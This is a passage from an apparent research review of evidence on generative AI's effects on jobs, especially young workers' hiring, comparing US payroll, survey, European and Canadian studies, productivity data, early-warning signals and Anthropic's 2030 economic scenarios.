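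### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings.

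Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Workers over 25 show no comparable gap, and total employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

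The 19% doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. The exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group in 2022, and their decline alone lowered the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, so the total fell by 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40, so young workers still fared worse than older ones.

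The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before.

The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, came from a stricter method that adjusts for whatever else was happening at each firm. By the simpler method, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the stricter estimates still point in the same direction, but vary in precision and changed more than the simpler ones when the team improved its data processing.

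### How well the other explanations fit

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for one characteristic at a time.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Margin of error |
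|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, partly because the most rate-sensitive occupations are in fields such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. But the measure of rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies and banks. The results stay similar without technology firms or computing occupations, so a slump in tech hiring can't fully explain them.

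Offshoring and remote work are harder to separate from AI because they affect the same jobs. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports on research arguing that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. But in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist, which offshoring can't easily explain. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and found that remote work accounts for much more of the decline in junior hiring. The two teams used different data, and neither has shown which is right.

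Education is the most serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may hurt graduates in particular, because language models are good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. But if graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. The payroll data can't show which of these explanations is right.

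The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the fall since 2020, but not the part since ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and had lost that advantage by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They then fell about another 17 points. A return to normal would have stopped in 2022, although employers who had hired far too many people might have cut back too far.

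The strongest evidence for AI as a cause of the declines is that they follow the way people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to estimate how automated Claude use is in each occupation. When that measure is one standard deviation higher, employment growth is about 10 points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, but less than 1 point lower among those over 50. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. The measure has the usual weaknesses of one company's usage records.

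### A much smaller gap in a national survey

The ADP sample has few firms with under ten employees and overrepresents exposed occupations. To check how far the results apply elsewhere, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole population. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the survey, where the interval includes zero.

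In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew 25 points more than less exposed ones in the survey but 7 points less in the ADP data. Some young people may have found office work at hospitals, schools and public agencies outside the ADP sample.

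The survey has problems too. The Census Bureau changed how it accounts for migration, which affects comparisons between years, and the gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points when the responses are unweighted. Even so, the 19% can't be applied to all young Americans, because it comes from a group of mostly larger firms. The evidence for the decline looks strongest in business services.

### Anthropic's "observed exposure"

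The exposure ratings in the main ADP comparison concern what AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic tried to measure what it already does. Their score, observed exposure, combines three sources: O\*NET's tasks, the Eloundou ratings and Anthropic's usage records. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1 and augmentation a weight of 0.5. The occupation's score adds up the results by working time:

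Observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × covered or not × weight for automation)

Suppose a clerk spends 40% of her time entering data, 30% writing letters, 20% scheduling and 10% filing paper. People mostly automate data entry with Claude, but they write letters together with it, so the time spent on letters counts half. AI could also speed up scheduling, but that use hardly appears in the records, so it adds nothing. Her observed exposure is 40% + 15% = 55%, although AI could in theory help with 90% of her time.

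Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%. The score should match the work that people hand over to AI more closely than a theoretical rating does, but an occupation can also score low because its workers prefer another company's product.

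Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with an exposure score of zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small rise could be due to chance.

Unemployment figures by occupation could easily miss the effect seen in the payroll data, because the survey records no previous occupation for graduates who never get a first job. Others go back to university or take other work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at how many people aged 22 to 25 start a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers. The result is only just statistically significant, but it comes from a different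 sample and exposure score than the payroll result.

### Hiring in France, Canada and Scandinavia

French data show a similar change. *Generative AI* (October 2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) cites a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and notes that jobs people can do remotely also tend to be the easiest to automate. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work in France too.

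Firms can hire fewer people without cutting jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations have also declined, and that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. If a company with 100 employees used to replace 20 people a year and now only 15 leave, it needs only 15 recruits to stay at 100, but young people looking for a first job have a quarter fewer openings. In that case, hiring may have fallen because fewer employees are leaving, perhaps due to a weak economy, and not because of AI.

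Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026, finding little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). This suggests a general slowdown, though AI could still have reduced hiring further in exposed jobs.

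Institut du Québec (2026) attributes stagnation in the province's vulnerable occupations to interest rates and, more recently, trade tensions. It adds that the public sector has led job growth since 2019, while most vulnerable jobs are in the private sector. Vulnerable occupations would then fall behind even if AI had no effect.

In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) compares young people there in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, and reports no evidence that AI has made young people particularly vulnerable. A Swedish study found that a weaker economy explains most of the fall in job adverts, but that young people are losing ground to older workers in AI-related fields (Örebro University, 2026).

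### Denmark compares firms that use AI with firms that don't

Many firms that employ people in exposed occupations may not use AI. If AI is causing the decline in youth employment, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as software development, accounting and customer support. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

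About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Where employers also supplied a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one at work, but only 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they used the saved time for other tasks.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no more for chatbot users than for non-users, and the study's data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Comparing only current earnings can mislead, because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users but had already earned that much more before chatbots existed.

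Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. But firms that encouraged chatbot use reduced their share of early-career workers by at most a third of a percentage point more than other firms did. If all of the 43% of employers that encouraged chatbots had made that extra reduction, the overall share would have fallen by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). It actually fell by about 0.6 points, so by this measure adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall.

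This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused much of the decline, at least up to 2024. However, many workers in the comparison group also used AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged their use. If AI reduced hiring in proportion to the share of users, the comparison would capture less than half of the effect. It would also miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

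Chatbot users became more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 points faster than other workers' earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter better-paid work. But the comparison is with everyone who kept working, most of whom stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new job pays more.

### Why the studies disagree

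Timing accounts for some of the disagreement. The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use, while the American payroll data from ADP run to June 2026. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew from 13 points in 2024 to about 20 by mid-2026. Bonin and colleagues, whose Danish payroll data run to late 2025, did find slower employment growth at small firms that had adopted AI early.

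The results also depend on which firms count as adopters. AI World describes a study of résumés and vacancies from 285,000 US firms, in which junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate AI. These firms have probably changed more than firms that only encourage their staff to use chatbots. But early 2023 seems too soon for ChatGPT to have replaced many juniors, and the firms that advertised these jobs may also be the ones that hired too fast during the pandemic.

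The studies also measure different outcomes, and their results on these are compatible. Hiring can fall while employment stays the same, as in France, and youth employment can fall without a rise in recorded unemployment, as in the US. The findings conflict over whether AI is the cause, with stronger support from exposed occupations than from firms that adopted it.

Pay is a weak indicator of AI's effect. In the ADP data, base salaries show little difference by age or exposure to AI, but they leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed jobs. Salaries also adjust slowly. A worker who produced 5% more and received a fifth of the gain as pay would earn 1% more, a change too small for the Danish study to distinguish from zero.

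### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one in 300 of the more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges US employers have typically made each month in recent years. The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building them may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

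When a company blames AI for job cuts, it may mean that the software already does the work, that managers expect it soon will, or that the company is cutting wage costs to pay for data centres. AI has replaced the people who left only in the first case.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors are likely to prefer hearing that a company is adopting new technology to hearing that sales are weak or that managers hired too many people, and a company that sells AI also advertises its product when it attributes job cuts to AI. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. Those industries are highly exposed to AI, but they are also where blaming AI for unrelated job cuts would be most believable.

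The count could also be far too low. A company that fears bad publicity may call the same cuts a restructuring. More importantly, the count includes only layoffs, while the payroll studies suggest that employers mostly adjust by not hiring. It would also miss a company that stops renewing contracts with freelancers or a call centre abroad.

Official records can measure job loss without relying on companies' explanations for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among workers with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI. To test a company's claim that AI replaced its workers, a researcher could check whether the department handled as much work a year later and whether the company had quietly hired replacements.

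### Productivity has not visibly accelerated

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, when many more people and firms began using AI.

A real gain could still be missing from this figure. A firm that adopts a new technology first has to spend time learning to use it. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units, and the firm takes three of them off their normal work to redesign its processes around AI. Measured productivity falls by 3%, although those three are building something valuable. If the redesign later raises output to 106, productivity will have dipped and then risen, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

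The Danish survey suggests this is happening. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved integrating AI into the workplace, and another 35% involved reviewing its output or ensuring compliance. Some of the integration work may end once firms finish reorganising, but the review and compliance work could continue indefinitely, which would permanently reduce the gain.

Output statistics also often miss improvements in quality and the value of free services. If an accountant gives clients better advice for the same fee, measured output may not change. If people ask a free chatbot instead of paying the accountant, measured output falls even if the advice is just as good.

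On the other hand, faster productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI was helping workers. Average output per hour also rises when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose juniors produce 60% as much per hour as other staff and their share of hours falls from 10% to 8%. Productivity rises by 0.8%, even though nobody produces more an hour. Building data centres can also raise output, whether or not anybody uses them productively.

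Firms' own reports are consistent with a small effect so far. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. They reported limited productivity gains but expected larger ones within three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

### How large would an effect have to be?

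Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is probably optimistic for the US. Suppose also that we know the average exactly and that each year's variation is independent. If AI adds δ points a year, the number of years before its effect exceeds the usual 95% margin of error is

*n* = (1.96 / δ)²

| Source of the estimate | AI's contribution per year | Years needed |
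|---|---|---|
| Executives' estimate for the past three years | 0.2 points | 96 |
| AI makes 6.3% of work hours 30% more productive, spread over three and a half years | 0.5 points | 15 |
| Executives' forecast for the next three years | 0.6 points | 11 |
| Tamkin and McCrory's estimate from Claude conversations | 1.8 points | 2 |

Even after that many years, researchers would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect. With three years of data, AI would have to add more than 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth to be detectable, which is over half of the latest growth rate. National productivity figures can therefore provide evidence against the largest claims within a few years, but researchers can't use them to distinguish a modest gain from none.

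Unemployment data could also miss a small effect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to unexposed workers. In a US labour force of roughly 170 million, that is about 425,000 people. Even if all 208,000 people in Goldman's count belonged to that quarter and were out of work at the same time, the test would probably miss them. The test would easily detect a doubling of that group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, comparable to the nationwide doubling in the 2007–2009 recession.

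Effects should stand out sooner in single industries, where they may be many times larger than the national average. If a 0.2-point rise in national productivity growth came entirely from industries that produce a tenth of output, productivity growth in those industries would rise by 2 points. Insee (2026), the French statistical office, sees signs of this in computer programming. Over the past two years, employment in the industry has turned down in both France and the US while value added has kept rising, and the cuts seem to fall mainly on young entrants. AI could explain this by letting fewer programmers produce more, but so could offshoring or the industry's recovery from pandemic over-hiring.

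## Which signals would give the best warning of disruption?

Disruption here means that demand for workers in an occupation falls so fast that many who do the work, or are training for it, have to find something else. By the time AI's effect shows up clearly in national statistics, many of the people affected may already be looking for other work. Forecasters therefore need signals that change earlier, and need to know how often those signals are false alarms.

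### Six criteria for a signal

- Lead time: it changes, and somebody publishes it, well before jobs disappear.
- A known population: it is clear which workers or firms it represents.
- Sensitivity to delegation: it responds when people hand work over to AI, and not only when they use AI more.
- A counterfactual: it comes with evidence of what would have happened without AI.
- Resistance to gaming: companies can't easily change it without changing how work gets done.
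- Comparability: it means the same thing after the next models come out.

No measure meets all six criteria, and some of them conflict. Evidence about the counterfactual usually takes time to collect, which shortens the lead time. Scores on a fixed test are comparable from year to year only until models approach the maximum score. The ratings below are judgements based on the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of measure.

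| Measure | Lead time | Known population | Detects delegation | Counterfactual | Hard to game | Comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Long | Yes | No | No | Fairly | Depends on the rater |
| Tests on whole pieces of work | Long | No | Partly | Human work on the same task | If the tasks stay secret | Until scores near the maximum |
| Human attention per accepted piece of work | Medium | Not yet | Yes | The team's own past | Only with failure rates | Yes |
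| Usage records | Medium | One company's users | Partly | No | No | Only with a fixed classifier |
| Surveys of workers and firms | Medium | In good samples | Barely | No | Fairly | If the wording stays the same |
| Spending on AI | Medium | Rarely | No | No | Fairly | Prices and quality change |
| Randomised experiments | Medium | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Soon out of date |
| Hiring in payroll records | Short | In large samples | Indirectly | With comparison firms | Yes | Yes |
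| National output and unemployment | None | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Among early signals, the most useful ranking is probably this:

1. Human attention per accepted piece of work, together with the later failure rate. If a team needs three hours for work that used to take eight, its employer could manage with fewer people, whether or not it has acted on this yet. The drawback is that few employers record the figure.
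2. Repeated tests on whole pieces of real work, including the cost of the AI and of checking its output. These are available now and give the longest warning, but employers may not use a capable system for years. METR's time horizons are a useful record of the trend, mostly for software tasks.
3. Automated requests from businesses, sorted by task. A rapid rise shows which occupations to examine.
4. Firms' repeat spending on AI per employee.
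5. Adoption rates. They are most useful for showing how much of the workforce the other signals could apply to.

The best confirming signal is junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily, compared with hiring in the same occupation at similar firms that don't. Employment and output in a single industry come next, and national statistics come last. Exposure scores can help identify where disruption might happen, but not when. Agent hours and layoffs that companies blame on AI rank low because both can rise without AI replacing anybody's work.

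### What recent forecasts got wrong

The case for watching early signals is stronger now that AI has spent 18 months improving faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
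| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
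| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

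Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He thought the faster progress since 2024 might partly revert to the older trend, and he misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

Forecasts were more accurate for more directly economic measures. The FrontierMath score was almost three times Todd's forecast, AI-assisted work was 1.4 times the usual forecast, and most forecasters were right about GDP and employment. Someone who watched only employment data would have missed nearly all of this progress, but raising a forecast of job losses in proportion to the surprise in mathematics would also have been a mistake.

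The lack of large employment effects so far is weak evidence about the future, because people who expect disruption in 2029 and people who expect none mostly made the same prediction for 2026. Todd's comparison is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, and because several concern mathematics and coding, so one surprise could explain more than one miss.

### Customer service as an example

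Customer service is a good occupation to watch because an AI agent can handle a customer contact from start to finish, and companies already log how each contact went. In Alibaba's 2024 experiment, the agent finished only about 2% of all chats alone. The table shows how each signal would look if that share were about to grow enough to disrupt jobs, and how it would look in a false alarm.

| Signal | Before disruption | In a false alarm |
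|---|---|---|
| Capability | On a random sample of all contacts, agents resolve a fast-growing share as well as staff do | Scores rise on routine questions but not on unusual problems or upset customers |
| Adoption | More employers install agents, even if staff report no more AI use than before | More staff use AI to draft replies, which they check and send themselves |
| Unreviewed delegation | Agents close more contacts alone, and customers don't come back more often | Agents start more chats but pass most of them to staff |
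| Spending | Employers renew and expand contracts while cutting their budgets for staff or outside call centres | Employers pay for trials and let them lapse |
| Junior hiring | Falls at employers with agents but holds up at similar ones without | Falls at both, and in jobs that AI can't do |

Hiring can fall sharply before anyone loses a job. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service workers and 300 leave each year. If AI agents take over 20% of the work and the number of contacts stays the same, the company needs 800 people. After the usual departures it has 700, so it hires 100 instead of 300, a drop of two-thirds. If better service leads customers to get in touch 10% more often, the company needs 880 people and hires 180.

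The order of events also helps identify false alarms. Goldschlag cites two studies, one of job adverts and one of career profiles, that found the decline in AI-exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release. AI agents can't have caused a fall in hiring that began before they could do the work. So a drop in customer service hiring should raise more concern if it begins a few months after AI agents start resolving customer contacts without human help than if it begins a year before.

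### Combining signals

Each signal should change a forecast according to how much more likely it is if disruption is coming than if it isn't:

Odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the signal if disruption is coming / chance of the signal if it isn't)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI will disrupt customer service jobs within two years. All figures here are invented.

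| Signal | Chance if disruption is coming | Chance if it isn't | Factor | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pass realistic tests | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Agents close many contacts alone, with no rise in repeat contacts | 60% | 10% | 6 | 55% |
| Junior hiring falls by a fifth | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 76% |

If hiring falls but agents still close few contacts alone, the final forecast is only 19%. Delegation matters most in this example because it would be rare in a false alarm, whereas hiring often falls for other reasons.

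Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is adjusted for the signals already counted. Employers rarely delegate work that AI can't do, so successful delegation partly duplicates the evidence from the test. An AI company's usage records and a customer's announcement may also describe the same contract.

How much a reading should move a forecast also depends on how surprising it is. Another record on a mathematics test should now change a forecast of job losses very little, because forecasters already expect rapid progress there. These readings should change it much more:

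- The success rate on whole projects rises enough that trying AI first saves time even after somebody checks the result.
- Several unrelated firms halve the human attention that each accepted piece of work takes, with no rise in failures.
- For two or three quarters in a row, firms that use AI heavily hire clearly fewer juniors than similar firms do for the same occupation.

The same measures can also lower a forecast of disruption. If firms had access to two new generations of models and still delegated no more of an occupation's work to them, fast progress on tests would be a poor guide to disruption in that occupation. A single quarter of national productivity growth should hardly raise or lower the forecast.

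### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Forecasters can use an economic model to work out what a set of readings would mean for jobs and wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the US economy built at Anthropic. It divides occupations into cognitive ones and all others. In the model, AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62% of workers. Five inputs describe AI, and the last three rows of this table are the model's results.

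| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI when those tasks come up | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use (natural logarithm) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
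| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The core of the model resembles the accounting formula. Multiplying the first three inputs by workers' 60% share of income gives the approximate gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to combined labour and capital. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because automation increases the demand for capital, so the economy adds machines and computing power.

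In the model, cognitive occupations need fewer people as AI takes over tasks, while demand for electricians, nursing assistants and others grows. Changing occupation takes time, so unemployment rises. In normal times, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive occupations. Two further inputs set how hard it is for displaced workers to switch and how fast other employers create openings. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. The modest scenario adds only a tenth of a percentage point to overall unemployment.

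Current data measure some of these inputs much better than others. Official surveys give good figures for the size of each occupational group and for normal job changes. The 14% comes from Anthropic's observed exposure score, a conservative measure of AI use, so it is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues chose the 10%, which nobody has measured directly, after looking at Census Bureau data on firms and reasoning that firms with AI still use it for few tasks. The gain per use is based on evidence from field trials and leading firms, and is about a quarter of what Tamkin and McCrory estimated from Claude conversations.

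The automation share is even less certain, because it depends on how companies classify conversations. The figure for new tasks is a guess informed by the decades before 2017. These two inputs greatly affect how many people have to move. In the substantial scenario, for example, AI performs 12% of all work. If that share is held fixed and the modest scenario's values are used for automation and new tasks, the model's equations imply that employment in cognitive occupations would eventually fall by about 2.6%. With the extreme scenario's values, it would fall by 7.5%. Better data on delegation would therefore improve a forecast of job losses even if estimates of total AI use stayed the same.

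Korinek and colleagues point out that the small labour market effects so far fit either a modest scenario or the beginning of an extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, but AI use should show sooner which one is under way. In mid-2026, AI performs 1.4% of all work in the model (10% of 14%). On the paper's growth curves, that share would reach 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one.

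The uncertainty about the starting level is larger than these gaps between scenarios. Todd's figure for AI-assisted tasks, which uses a different definition, was already 5.7% at the end of 2025. Growth is therefore more informative than the level. In a survey that used the same question in both years, the share would rise by about a third in the modest scenario, double in the substantial one and more than triple in the extreme one.

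The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 US adults imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, but this is evidence of what the public expects, not of what AI will do. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out recessions, new government policies and rapid advances in robotics.

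### Does organisational change set the pace?

In the extreme scenario, firms go from using AI for 10% of the tasks it affects to using it for 60% within three and a half years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to doubt that firms could change so quickly. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies changed how they test drugs. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would remove such bottlenecks itself.

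Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Their position is compatible with very large effects over a longer period. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

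Todd's comparison fits their view, because capability exceeded forecasts by much more than use did. But adoption may be slow because firms take time to reorganise around AI that could already do the work, or because AI still fails at the open-ended parts of the job, which tests often leave out. A better model could quickly remove the second obstacle. The startup experiment supports the first explanation, since startups found 44% more uses for AI after learning how other firms had reorganised. Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work supports the second for that workplace, since no model met the standard it expects of an employee.

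Four kinds of data would help to separate the two views:

| What to measure | If organisations set the pace | If capability sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation at similar firms after a major model release | Rises mainly at firms that had already reorganised | Rises at most firms within months |
| Time between AI passing a realistic test and firms delegating that work | Stays at several years | Shrinks with each generation of models |
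| Staff needed per unit of output at new and old firms | New firms need far fewer people, and old ones are slow to catch up | Old firms catch up quickly |
| Human work needed to connect AI to a firm's data and procedures | Stays high | Falls as agents do more of it |

Anthropic delegated a great deal of work within months, but this doesn't settle the question because it has unusually capable models and is unusually willing to reorganise around them. A better test would give the same new agent to a random half of a group of ordinary firms, then offer help with reorganising to a random half of the firms with the agent and a random half of those without it. If the agent alone led to much more delegation, capability would be the tighter limit. If the agent increased delegation only when firms also had help reorganising, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about those firms.

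### Better official data

US agencies already hold much of the information that could confirm disruption earlier, but in separate places. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Goldschlag recommends linking these sources and adding AI questions to existing surveys. The most relevant of his 11 recommendations concern hiring.

| Proposal | What it would add | Delay | Main difficulty |
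|---|---|---|---|
| Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Hires and departures by occupation, from millions of unemployment insurance records | About three quarters | Access to tax forms, or new reporting rules in each state |
| Link these records to firms' survey answers about AI | A comparison of hiring at firms with and without AI | About three quarters | Firms choose whether to adopt AI |
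| Add the National Directory of New Hires | Much faster data on hiring | Employers report within 20 days | Combining records from different agencies |
| Ask about AI in the monthly survey of job openings | Hires and layoffs at firms that use AI | Monthly | Firms may not know which changes AI caused |

Large administrative records matter because surveys include few people from any particular group. The government's main household survey covers about 65,000 homes a month. If it included 60,000 workers, and one in 2,000 were a young person in the occupation of interest, the sample would contain about 30 such people. The counts from two independent samples could then differ by as much as half through chance alone. Payroll companies such as ADP have enough records to avoid this problem, but those records cover only their own clients' employees.

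Linking businesses' answers about AI use to their hiring records would be the most valuable improvement. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's longer AI questionnaire last winter. If 18% of them used AI, researchers could compare hiring at roughly 21,000 AI-using firms with hiring at similar firms that don't use it over several years. This would show whether junior hiring fell at firms that use AI or only in occupations that look exposed to it, though it wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference.

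Statistical agencies already handle confidential data, so they could link the records internally without exposing individual workers or firms. Publishing detailed results is harder. To protect confidentiality, the Census Bureau already withholds about 28% of the state-level figures from the business survey it runs every two weeks, and an early warning about one occupation in one state could involve even smaller groups.

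Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a faster signal, a Generative AI Intensity Index that would combine surveys with usage data from AI companies. The companies would convert text, images and other output into a common unit based on tokens, then report totals by industry and region. The US standards agency, NIST, would set rules for measurement and privacy. The companies already meter this use, so their customers would have no new forms to fill in.

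Brookings's privacy plan conflicts with the need for accurate industry figures, because it would have companies remove identifying details and aggregate the data before sharing it. Goldschlag doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to assign them to industries. Statistical agencies could assign them instead, but they would need the customers' names. Even then, a law firm's AI use might be counted under the software industry if the firm bought its AI through a software supplier.

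The index would also measure activity instead of delegation or value. Brookings suggests that a surge of AI use in legal services could warn of lower demand for lawyers, but lawyers might also be using AI to take on more cases. Brookings also argues that heavy use alongside weak productivity growth would mean that GDP misses some of the benefits, but much of the use might instead produce nothing valuable.

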